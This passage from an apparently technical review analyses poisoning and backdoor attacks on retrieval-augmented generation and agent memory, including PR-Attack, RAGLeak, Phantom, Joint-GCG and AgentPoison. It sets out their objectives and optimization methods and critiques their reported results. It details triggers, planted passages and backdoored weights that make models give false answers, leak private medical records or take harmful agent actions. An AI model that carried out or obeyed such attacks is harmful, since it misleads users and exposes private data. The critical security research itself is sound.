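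$$\min_{\phi,\;p_1^{*},\dots,p_M^{*}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[-\log P(y_i^{*}\mid q_i,R_i,t,\phi)-\log P(y_i\mid q_i,R_i,\phi)-\lambda\,s(q_i,p_i^{*})\Big]$$

where each $R_i$ is the solution to a second problem:

$$R_i=\arg\max_{S\subset\mathcal{D}\cup\{p_1^{*},\dots,p_M^{*}\},\;|S|=k}\;\sum_{p\in S}s(q_i,p)$$

In this bilevel problem, the lower level is ordinary top-$k$ retrieval. The upper level adjusts the planted passages and the soft prompt, accounting for how changes to the passages affect retrieval. The last term of the upper-level objective rewards passages that resemble their questions, with weight $\lambda$.

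The first two terms force the generator to respond to the trigger. A generator that ignored it would give the false answer with some probability $a$ and the correct one with some probability $b$, with or without the trigger. Since $a+b$ can't exceed 1, the two terms would sum to at least $2\log 2\approx1.39$, the value at $a=b=0.5$. The sum is only 0.21 for a generator that gives the false answer with probability 0.9 when the trigger is present and the correct answer with probability 0.9 when it is absent.

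Solving the lower level of the bilevel problem only requires sorting the passages by similarity. The soft prompt does not affect this ranking because the retriever never receives it, so the two parts of the attack interact only inside the generator.

### Alternating between passage and prompt

Jiao, Wang and Yang improve the passages and the soft prompt in turn. Each planted passage has 20 tokens, and they represent it as a table of probabilities, with one distribution over the vocabulary for each position. To get actual text, they sample a token from each distribution. Gradients can't pass through the sampling step, so they estimate the direction of improvement from the objective's value at two nearby points:

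$$\hat g=\frac{h(P+\mu u)-h(P)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $P$ is the table of probabilities, $h$ is the question's contribution to the objective, $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is a small step. If the step raises the objective, the update moves $P$ in the opposite direction. The procedure runs for several rounds and retrieves again before each update, since the new text may rank differently.

They then hold the passages fixed and update the soft prompt. This half is easier because the generator's output changes smoothly with the 15 vectors, so ordinary gradient descent works. After some rounds, they return to the passages.

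The two halves use gradients of very different precision. The estimate $\hat g$ always lies along the random direction $u$, and in $n$ dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. With 20 positions and Llama-2's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $n$ is 640,000 and the cosine is about 1/800. A shortlist of 200 tokens would raise it to about 1/63. Many rounds can average out the noise, but the soft prompt gets an exact gradient every time, so it may well account for most of the attack's effect.

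The theoretical complexity guarantee claimed in the paper is a count of the operations needed for a chosen number of rounds. It doesn't establish that the search converges or that the resulting passage and prompt are close to the best pair.

### Results on six small models

The experiments used Contriever as the retriever and gave the generator five passages per question. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. The attack success rate (ASR) was 91–100%, averaging 97%, across six generators with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO).

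On Natural Questions with Vicuna, *PR-Attack* succeeded 93% of the time. The strongest baseline, GGPP, which adds a prefix that steers the retriever towards a planted passage, reached 79%. Prompt poisoning, which injects malicious text into the prompt without planting passages, reached 76%, and PoisonedRAG reached 62%.

The table gives the results on Natural Questions for all six generators. The "Independent" column is calculated, not measured, and shows how often at least one of the two single attacks would succeed if their successes were independent.

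| Generator | Prompt poisoning | PoisonedRAG, one passage | Independent | GGPP | PR-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76% | 62% | 91% | 79% | 93% |
| Llama-2 7B | 81% | 70% | 94% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28% | 82% | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 11% | 61% | 65% | 73% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 25% | 62% | 72% | 77% | 99% |

On the two 7-billion-parameter models, the coordinated attack did about as well as two unrelated attacks would have together. The large gains were on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.2, the two smallest models, where prompt poisoning rarely worked. Injected text depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, while a soft prompt is trained on the specific model it will control. The gains on small models may therefore come from training the soft prompt rather than from coordinating it with the passage.

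### Does coordination explain the success?

Jiao, Wang and Yang argue that attacking the prompt and corpus together works better because each attack changes the effect of the other. Their comparison with attacks on only one of them can't establish this, because it changes several things at once.

PoisonedRAG was limited to one planted passage per question in this comparison, although it normally uses five, as *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) notes. This limit is a reasonable test of what an attacker can do with little access to the corpus, but it puts PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), would be a fairer baseline because it was designed for one passage per question.

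The attacker in *PR-Attack* also supplies the prompt and trains it on the false answers, which attackers in the corpus baselines can't do. The soft prompt has 61,440 trainable parameters for Llama-2 7B, so it might store the false answers to a modest list of questions. If so, the trigger would produce them without any planted passage. Running the trained soft prompt with a clean corpus would test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. It also doesn't test a passage and a soft prompt that were optimized separately, which would isolate the effect of coordination.

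It also doesn't report how often the planted passages reached the top five, so readers can't separate the effects of retrieval and generation on the ASR. Changing the number of tokens in the passage made little difference to the ASR. This could be because the passage's content matters less than the soft prompt, or because a short passage is enough.

Accuracy without the trigger supports the same conclusion, since the attacked system was more accurate than an ordinary RAG system with a clean corpus in all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

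| Generator | Ordinary RAG, range over three datasets | PR-Attack without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 81–86% | 89–92% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80–87% | 84–90% |
| GPT-J 6B | 77–80% | 89–92% |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 83–92% | 91–97% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65–70% | 93–96% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 62–77% | 92–96% |

Jiao, Wang and Yang present this as evidence of stealth, but a planted false passage shouldn't make a system more accurate. The improvement probably comes from the second term of the objective, which trains the soft prompt to give the correct answers to the target questions. If the accuracy test used those same questions, as the description suggests, only the attacked system had been trained on the answers. A harmless soft prompt trained on the same answers would have been a better control. The test would also miss any loss of accuracy on questions outside the target list, which are most of what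 a real user would ask.

A later attack, *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating the two components. It plants five passages and appends to each query a written instruction for the generator to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. The instruction also moves the query's vector towards the planted passages. The attacker doesn't need either model's parameters or any knowledge of what the user will ask. Across eight generators, including GPT-OSS-120B, the attack's ASR on Natural Questions was 96–100%, compared with 80–100% for PoisonedRAG.

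Wang and colleagues then removed the planted passages. Because the exact false answer now rarely appeared, they switched to a looser rule that also counted any response containing a significant word from the attacker's question. Even under this rule, without retrieval, the instruction succeeded in at most 9% of cases for eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and in 74% for the ninth. With retrieval from a clean corpus, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

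The written instruction alone could change the subject of the answer, at least for some models, but it produced the chosen falsehood only with the passages. This is almost inevitable because the instruction contains the attacker's question but not the false answer. The passages, in turn, are unlikely to be retrieved for unrelated questions without the instruction. Because the two parts depend on each other by design, this is a clearer case of coordination than *PR-Attack*.

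The size of the gain over PoisonedRAG is less certain. Wang and colleagues used a single target question and false answer for each dataset, while PoisonedRAG had a different target for every query. One easy target could account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also list average success rates of 98.125% for their attack and 97.167% for *PR-Attack*. The *PR-Attack* figure is exactly the average of the 18 results in the *PR-Attack* paper, so they apparently did not rerun that attack. The two averages also cover different models.

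### Who can supply the prompt?

Jiao, Wang and Yang justify giving the attacker control of the prompt by citing public marketplaces where people buy and share prompts. Those sites deal mainly in written text. A soft prompt is a file of numbers made for one model, and a user would need to run that model and load the file into it. The attacker also needs access to the model's internals to train the soft prompt. These requirements rule out most commercial chatbots and make the attack resemble distributing an altered model more than selling a prompt.

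Written prompts are easier to spread. In *AIP*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) attack the instructional prompts that people copy from one another and seldom check. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate texts, to find natural-language prompts that change what the retriever returns. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time while preserving normal function. The soft prompt, by contrast, affects only generation.

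Activating the trigger is another difficulty. *MIRAGE* (2025), which describes an attack without triggers, objects that trigger-based attacks on RAG depend on tampering with the query. In the earthquake example, the attacker has to do this at the right moment, in a prompt that somebody else is using. A marketplace seller can't do that after the sale. A service provider that hosts the prompt could, but it could also replace the prompt with one that states the false answer. The planted passage would then mainly give the answer a source to cite.

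### Fine-tuning the generator to respond to a trigger

An attacker who changes the generator's weights doesn't need a special prompt. Yuefeng Peng and colleagues used this approach in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, first posted in November 2024, to make the system reveal the private documents it retrieves, such as medical records. Anyone who can send a query containing the trigger can then read parts of the corpus.

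The attacker adds poisoned examples to the data that somebody uses to fine-tune the generator. Each example contains some stand-in documents, a question and the trigger, and the desired response is a copy of the documents. Ordinary examples keep their normal answers. If $D_b$ is the ordinary data, $D_p$ the poisoned data and $\psi$ the generator's weights, fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\log P_\psi(y\mid x)-\sum_{(x^{*},y^{*})\in D_p}\log P_\psi(y^{*}\mid x^{*})$$

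*RAGLeak* writes the objective in this form. It is the standard loss for training a language model, and minimizing it raises the probability of each token in the desired response given everything before it. The second sum, which trains the attack, differs from the first only in its data.

Here the generator learns to copy whatever documents are in the prompt, whereas the soft prompt in *PR-Attack* learns answers to particular questions. Because the copying task is the same in every poisoned example, the attacker can train on invented documents and later extract real ones without knowing anything about the victim's corpus or retriever.

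Peng and colleagues tested three generators on four sets of medical questions, with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The retriever was an unaltered public model that returned three documents. An attack succeeded if the response revealed at least one of them. In each pair of figures below, the first is the best result from three existing prompt injections that tell a cleanly fine-tuned generator to repeat its context, and the second is the result from the backdoor.

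| Generator | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% / 98.4% | 43.8% / 98.6% | 40.8% / 98.8% | 44.2% / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% / 98.6% | 65.2% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 95.2% | 52.6% / 98.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% / 94.2% | 0.2% / 95.4% | 0.6% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 89.8% |

Gemma almost never followed the injected commands, but the backdoor worked on it about 94% of the time on average. Resistance to injected commands evidently does not protect a model when the behaviour is in its weights. The attack also transferred between datasets. MMLU has no training questions, so the models tested on it were fine-tuned on MedMCQA.

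For Llama on PubMedQA, the backdoor succeeded less often than an ordinary injection. Peng and colleagues do not explain this exception, although they describe the backdoor's performance as consistently strong.

The backdoor needed little poisoned data. With Llama on MedQA, poisoning 3% of the examples gave an attack success rate of 97.6%, and 9% gave 99.4%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the trigger ranged from 51.2% to 56.6%, compared with 52.8% for the clean model, and showed no steady decline as the poisoning rate rose. In a second version of the attack, the generator paraphrased the documents instead of copying them. This was harder, and the average success rate on Gemma was 64%.

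### RAGLeak

*RAGLeak* (Yuchen Chen et al., 2026) trains the generator to output the documents in an encoded form that the attacker decodes. It assumes a stronger attacker, who trains the whole generator and then publishes it or supplies it to a customer. The default poisoning rate is 40%, eight times the rate in the earlier attack.

The higher rate probably reflects a harder task. A language model can already copy text from its prompt, so the earlier backdoor only had to connect that ability to a trigger, whereas an encoding has to be learned. Chen and colleagues found that most of the improvement came by a rate of 20–40%, and that normal performance began to suffer above 40%. An attacker who supplies the finished model can choose any rate, but someone who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset would struggle to reach 40%.

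The main tests used three generators from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, each with about 3 billion parameters. Success required a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 between the recovered text and the retrieved documents. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording in two texts matches in the same order. The table gives the range across the three generators and includes verbatim copying from the earlier attack for comparison.

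| Documents | Clean generator | Verbatim backdoor | RAGLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 94–100% | 91–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 63–72% | 58–73% |
| Python code | 40–44% | 87–97% | 86–88% |

Encoding the documents lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Both attacks did worse on emails, which suggests that the emails themselves were harder to reproduce. On code, the 86–88% success rate overstates the backdoor's effect. Generators without a backdoor were also counted as succeeding in at least 40% of cases, because the code they wrote naturally resembled the code they retrieved. The backdoor added 43 to 46 percentage points to that baseline.

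Without the trigger, answer quality barely changed. BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference, differed by at most 0.02 from the clean generator's. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most two points for medical conversations, and it stayed between 54% and 86% on the other two datasets. The attack also worked on newer and larger models, including Qwen3.5-4B (71–100% ASR) and Llama-3.1-8B (79–100%).

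Users can be exposed to a backdoor without downloading a full model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates reliable backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users merge into a model they already have. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and users often do little more than a quick check before deploying them. Chen and colleagues also trained their backdoors with LoRA.

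### Effects without the trigger

A backdoor should do nothing when its trigger is absent, but fine-tuning can have broader effects. Peng and colleagues ran the three existing prompt injections, none of which contained the trigger, on Gemma before and after adding the backdoor.

| Injection | Original Gemma | Cleanly fine-tuned | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Second | 0.2% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
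| Third | 0.4% | 0.6% | 18.0% |

These figures are for MedMCQA. The middle column, taken from the main experiment, rules out the simplest alternative explanation, which is that any fine-tuning on medical questions would have made Gemma more obedient. The poisoned examples must be responsible, and Peng and colleagues suggest that these examples strengthened a general tendency to repeat the context.

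The results show that outsiders who don't know the trigger could still get the documents out. A defender could also notice the problem, because a standard injection test would find that the model leaks far more often than its clean counterpart. All three injections asked for the behaviour that the backdoor had taught, so the results don't show that a backdoored generator becomes more obedient in general, for instance to a passage telling it to stop checking its sources.

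### Adding an altered retriever

Neither fine-tuning attack changes the retriever. An attacker who wants to steal documents has little reason to change it, because any private document counts as a success and the attacker can choose the subject through the wording of the query.

Retrieval matters much more for false answers. In the BALD-RAG driving scene with the trash bin, the altered generators failed only when the planted passage wasn't retrieved. An altered retriever could retrieve the passage in those cases.

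Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a trigger with little meaning, and adding it to a query left the three retrieved documents unchanged in 80–86% of cases. A trigger that completely changes a generator's behaviour can thus have little effect on a clean retriever. To use one trigger for both stages, an attacker would have to train the retriever to respond to it as well, or choose a trigger with enough meaning to affect retrieval by itself.

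The possible gain also depends on what the planted passages say. In the rerun of TrojanRAG, most attacks with false passages failed despite perfect retrieval, because the generator checked its sources. A generator trained to accept passages when the trigger appears could in principle prevent most of those failures. But DisarmRAG reached 94% on the same dataset with an unaltered generator by adding an instruction passage. Changing the generator's weights could add at most six points to that result, and the attacker would have to get a second altered model installed.

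## Passages optimized against retriever and generator at once

An attacker who can't get an altered model or prompt into the victim's system can still tune text against both the retriever and the generator. With a trigger, this text can act like a backdoor even though both models are unchanged. The attack's effect must then come from the wording of a planted passage or the trigger. These attacks are therefore useful for studying coordination, because researchers can tune text for retrieval and generation in turn or together and compare the results.

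### Phantom: retrieval first, then the response

Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues posted Phantom in May 2024 and published it in 2026. The attack plants one passage that is meant to rank among the top five retrieved results only when the question contains an everyday trigger, such as the name of a company or celebrity.

One part of the passage handles retrieval. If $Q_t$ is a sample of questions with the trigger and $Q_c$ a sample without it, the first stage in effect maximizes

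$$\frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q\in Q_t}s(q,p^{*})-\frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q\in Q_c}s(q,p^{*})$$

over the tokens in that part. Where TrojanRAG retrains the encoder, Phantom moves the passage's vector by changing its words.

Getting the passage retrieved reliably takes many optimized tokens. Chaudhari and colleagues used "Xbox" as the trigger and Contriever as the retriever, and their passage missed the top five for 82% of triggered questions with 32 optimized tokens, 56% with 64 and 4% with 128. A passage that only repeated the trigger never reached the top five. DPR was harder to attack. Even with 256 tokens, the passage missed its top five 29–62% of the time, depending on the trigger.

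The rest of the passage consists of a command and a string of tokens that makes the generator more likely to obey it. In the second stage, Chaudhari and colleagues keep the retrieval part fixed and tune this string to minimize

$$-\sum_{q\in Q_t}\log P\big(y^{*}\mid q,\,R(q,\mathcal{D}\cup\{p^{*}\}),\,I\big)$$

where $y^{*}$ is the opening of the response that the attacker wants. They use a variant of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers developed for attacking language models directly. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the best.

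The table shows what the second stage added to attacks meant to produce a hostile answer about the company or person named in the trigger. Each figure is the share of 25 triggered questions that produced such an answer, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Vicuna-7B, command only | Vicuna-7B, tuned | Gemma-7B, command only | Gemma-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 57.3% | 89.3% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
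| LeBron James | 17.3% | 81.3% | 50.7% | 82.7% |
| Xbox | 68.0% | 88.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |

Two other generators, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, needed no second stage because the command alone succeeded on them 80–96% of the time. None of the four generators needed the second stage when the goal was a refusal to answer, but those results overstate the attack's effect, because the Gemma models already declined about half of the questions. With "Spotify" as the trigger, Gemma-7B's refusals rose only from 57% to 67%.

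Tuning a passage for one generator can make it less effective against another. Passages tuned for Gemma-7B produced hostile answers from Vicuna 29%, 23% and 47% of the time for the three triggers in the table. For Amazon and Xbox, these rates are well below those of the untuned command. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's generator may therefore do better to skip the second stage. Chaudhari and colleagues skipped it when they attacked two commercial models of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to answer 51–68% of triggered questions, and GPT-4 refused 11–25%.

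### One search with two gradients

Tuning a passage for the generator after tuning it for the retriever can undo some of the work on retrieval, because any change to the passage moves its vector. *Joint-GCG*, which Haowei Wang, Rupeng Zhang and colleagues posted in June 2025 and presented at AAAI in 2026, is designed to avoid this by improving both at every step. In its main form, the attack has no trigger. It plants one passage for each target question, containing the question, a false statement and 32 tunable tokens.

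The search minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=(1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{I}\big[p^{*}\in R\big]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}=-s(q,p^{*}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=-\log P(y^{*}\mid q,R,I)$$

Here $R$ is the set of top-k passages, and the indicator sets the generation loss to zero when the planted passage isn't in $R$. Because that loss is never negative, the formula as written can give a passage outside the top-k a better score than one inside it. The high retrieval rates in the experiments suggest that the actual search didn't work this way, and the preprint describes a plain weighted sum.

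GCG needs a table of gradients with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token went in that position. The retriever and the generator produce tables that don't line up.

The columns differ because the models have different vocabularies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues train a small network on the tokens that both models share to convert the generator's vector for a token into the retriever's. They then express every retriever token as a weighted mix of generator tokens, which gives a matrix for converting the columns. On shared tokens held out from training, the network's output was closest to the right retriever token 98% of the time, though the figure for simple linear regression was 95%. Building the matrix takes about two hours for each pair of models, and the attacker can reuse it.

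The rows differ because the models split text in different places. The retriever might divide "backdoor" into "back" and "door", and the generator might divide it into "backd" and "oor". The attack assigns each retriever token's gradient to its characters, then averages over the characters in each generator token. "backd" would get four fifths of its retriever gradient from "back" and one fifth from "door".

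Once the tables line up, the search still has to decide how much each should count. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how securely the planted passage is ranked:

$$\alpha=1-\sigma(P),\qquad P=\frac{s(q,p^{*})-s(q,p_0)}{\bar d}$$

where $p_0$ is the highest-ranked genuine passage, $\bar d$ is the average gap in similarity between neighbouring passages in the top-k, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the best genuine passage scores 0.74 and the average gap is 0.02. A planted passage at 0.70 has $P=-2$, so retrieval gets 88% of the weight. At 0.80, $P$ is 3 and retrieval gets only 5%, which frees the search to work on the answer.

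The preprint reverses this formula, which would give retrieval the most weight once it was already assured. The published version fits the stated purpose. In both versions, the weight depends only on similarity scores, not on gradient size, so equal weights would not give the two models equal influence if one model's gradients were much larger than the other's.

### How much does simultaneous tuning gain?

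Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that their attack's success rate is on average 5% higher than that of earlier methods, and at most 25% higher. The 25-point gain is over plain GCG, which tunes the passage only for the generator. That comparison shows that tuning for retrieval helps, but doesn't test whether the passage should be tuned for both at once.

LIAR, a 2024 attack by Tan and colleagues, is a better baseline for that question. It alternates between optimizing against the retriever and the generator, much as *PR-Attack* alternates between passage and prompt. In these experiments, it ran eight steps on retrieval, then eight on generation, with half of the tunable tokens reserved for each. Across all 12 combinations of retriever, generator and dataset, *Joint-GCG* beat LIAR by 3.7 points on average and 9 at most. It beat the better baseline in each case by an average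 of 2.4 points.

Even that lead depends on how one counts steps. Out of 64 steps, LIAR spends only 32 on the generator, while the combined search uses all 64 to optimize against both models at once. In an appendix to the longer preprint, LIAR gets 128 steps, and so also has 64 for each model. The table shows the share of responses containing the false answer, with Contriever as the retriever.

| Dataset and generator | GCG, 64 steps | LIAR, 64 steps | LIAR, 128 steps | Joint-GCG, 64 steps |
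|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| MS MARCO, Qwen2-7B | 91.0% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | 72.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2-7B | 70.0% | 86.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2-7B | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

When LIAR runs for 128 steps, the attack's average lead over it shrinks from about four points to less than one, and LIAR does better on Natural Questions with Llama-3. Wang, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their attack wins on every dataset and generator, and they stress that it needs half as many steps. But each of its steps uses gradients from both models, while each of LIAR's uses gradients from only one. The 128-step comparison is fairer because the two attacks then compute about the same number of gradients.

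The ablation supports the same conclusion. The search uses retrieval information twice, first in the combined gradient that shortlists token swaps and then in the loss that picks the best candidate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn. The effect was clearest on Natural Questions, where plain GCG did worst.

| Where the search uses the retriever | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
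| Nowhere (plain GCG) | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Gradient only | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| Choice of candidate only | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Both | 92.0% | 95.0% |

Using either the combined gradient or the retrieval loss in candidate selection recovers most of the difference. Averaged over all three datasets, dropping the combined gradient lowered the score by about one point (the paper reports two), and dropping the retrieval loss from candidate selection lowered it by about three. An attacker could therefore skip the conversion of vocabularies and token boundaries, check each candidate's similarity to the question, and lose very little.

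In another test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced their alignment of token boundaries with a simpler conversion that fed the generator's tokens through the retriever. The attack success rate on Natural Questions with Llama-3 fell to 81%, ten points lower than with no retriever gradient.

They also compared the adaptive weight with several fixed weights, using Contriever and Llama-3, and it matched or beat them all. This supports adjusting the weight during the search, at least for that pair of models.

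The direct comparison with Phantom is smaller, with 25 questions per trigger and a single run. Both attacks used the same triggers, started from passages already tuned for retrieval, and aimed to stop the system from answering. After 32 further steps, *Joint-GCG* led by 88% to 80% for "Amazon", 92% to 84% for "Xbox" and 96% to 88% for "iPhone". Each gap is two questions. *Joint-GCG* could apparently also change 128 tokens, compared with eight for Phantom's second stage, so some of its lead may come from having more text to work with.

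### What the attacker has to know

Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to both models' parameters and can see which passages the victim's retriever returns, perhaps because the system cites its sources. To test whether the attacker needs to see the real passages, they tuned the attack against ten synthetic passages per question, written by GPT-4o mini. They report results for MS MARCO.

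| Retriever and generator | Untuned passage | Tuned with synthetic passages | Tuned with real top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Contriever, Qwen2-7B | 49.0% | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| BGE, Qwen2-7B | 27.0% | 36.7% | 92.0% |

The synthetic passages preserved only 15–26% of the gain from tuning. With Contriever, the planted passage still reached the top five every time, so all the loss was at generation. The tuned tokens seem to work in combination with the particular passages around them. Changes to the corpus after the attacker has finished could therefore weaken the attack, though the experiments don't test this.

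Transfer to another generator was similarly limited. With BGE as the retriever, passages tuned for Llama-3 succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2, as did passages tuned for Qwen2 on Llama-3. Those rates were 14 and 10 points higher than for untuned passages, but far below the 87–92% on the model the passages were tuned for. Tuning raised the success rate on GPT-4o by two points.

Transfer rates between retrievers are much higher, but the joint objective can explain little of this. Untuned passages reached Contriever's top five 98% of the time because they begin with a copy of the question, and passages tuned on BGE reached it 96% of the time. Tuning on Contriever raised retrieval by BGE from 70% to 87%, but plain GCG, which doesn't tune for retrieval, reached 84%.

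An attacker can also coordinate the stages without combining gradients. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, use a small language model to write variants of a genuine passage. They discard any too dissimilar to the question, then keep the one that makes the small model least likely to give the correct answer. When they can't access the retriever, they use a public text encoder instead.

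In a test on 100 questions from Natural Questions, the attack lowered GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy from 82% to 45–68%, depending on which small model wrote the passages. The system used Contriever as its retriever. Giving the attacker access to that retriever made the passages more similar to the questions but didn't produce more wrong answers, with accuracy at 50–71%. The attack has an easier goal than *Joint-GCG* because any wrong answer counts as a success.

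### AgentPoison: tuning the trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) applies the idea to agents, which use a language model to choose actions. Such an agent may store earlier tasks and their solutions, retrieve the most similar ones when a new task arrives, and imitate them. The attacker plants a few false memories, each of which records a harmful action as the solution to an ordinary request containing the trigger. *AgentPoison* tunes the trigger itself, which appears in both those memories and the attacked request.

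If $q\oplus t$ is a request with trigger $t$, the search solves

$$\min_t\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

The first two losses concern retrieval. With $f$ for the encoder, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ for the centres of clusters of ordinary memories, and $\bar f(t)$ for the average vector of the triggered requests in a sample $Q$, they are

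$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert f(q\oplus t)-c_n\rVert,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert f(q\oplus t)-\bar f(t)\rVert$$

Minimizing the uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}$ moves triggered requests away from ordinary memories, and minimizing the compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}$ draws those requests together. The planted memories contain the same trigger, so they end up in the same remote cluster, where few genuine memories are close enough to be retrieved instead. The attack leaves the encoder unaltered and only has to search for trigger words that the encoder already places far from ordinary memories.

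The target loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}$ is the negative of the average probability that the language model chooses the harmful action, and the coherence loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}$ penalizes triggers that read unnaturally. The search follows the gradients of the two retrieval losses and uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}$ to filter candidates. The language model therefore affects which triggers are kept but doesn't guide the search directly.

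Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, each with two language models and two kinds of retriever. In 81% of triggered requests on average, every retrieved memory was planted. The final harmful effect, such as a collision, occurred 63% of the time, so the abstract's average success rate of over 80% can only be the retrieval figure. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than one point on average.

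The end-to-end figure is hard to interpret. With Llama-3 and one of the retrievers, the health-records agent chose the target action in 7.7% of cases after retrieving planted memories, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9%. Most of those effects must have had another cause. That agent completed 33% of its tasks correctly without an attack, so ordinary mistakes may have been counted as successful attacks. The results don't include how often the same effects occurred in unattacked agents, which would show whether this happened.

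The ablation used GPT-3.5. Each pair gives the retrieval rate, then the end-to-end success rate.

| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 80.0% / 56.8% | 65.5% / 58.6% | 98.9% / 58.3% |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4% / 51.0% | 25.5% / 42.0% | 65.6% / 37.7% |
| Without compactness | 63.0% / 54.0% | 38.6% / 47.0% | 82.0% / 59.0% |
| Without target loss | 81.3% / 55.1% | 57.1% / 45.9% | 90.2% / 83.6% |
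| Without coherence | 83.5% / 57.7% | 67.7% / 52.8% | 95.4% / 70.5% |

The uniqueness loss clearly matters for retrieval, which drops by 23 to 40 points without it. The target loss makes the optimization joint, but its value is much less certain. Removing it lowered end-to-end success by 2 points for driving and 13 for question answering but raised it by 25 for health records. Average success across the three agents was slightly higher without it, at 61.5% compared with 57.9%.

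### Later tests on agents with memory

*MEMSAD* (2026), a later study of defences for agent memory, confirms that AgentPoison's trigger controls retrieval well. In a memory of 1,000 entries, the planted ones came up for every triggered request. But the agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, took the harmful action only 20% of the time when it answered in plain text and 48% when it could use tools. *MEMSAD* had assumed a rate of 68%, based on the original results, and attributes the shortfall in plain text to the model's safety training.

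AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory. Many agents instead decide what to store and summarize or rewrite it first, so a trigger has to survive the rewriting. Chen and colleagues found that a single-token trigger achieved 79% retrieval, but *MemPoison* (2026), which describes an attack on agents that rewrite their memories, reports low retrieval and attack success with one token. Removing the text that ties the trigger to the harmful content made the attack fail completely, because the agent could discard the trigger or store the two separately.

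When an attack must pass three stages, tuning it for one can interfere with the others. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four attacks that place text on web pages and wait for an agent to read and remember it. When the text was tuned for retrieval, the agent stored the harmful content in 47.3% of cases, down from 59.4%. The agent's rewriting of the text then reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

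Their own attack, PipePoison, runs each draft through a local copy of the whole process and revises it for whichever stage is holding it back. If $w$, $r$ and $u$ are the draft's scores for being stored, retrieved and acted on, the losses for the three stages are

$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=wr(1-u)$$

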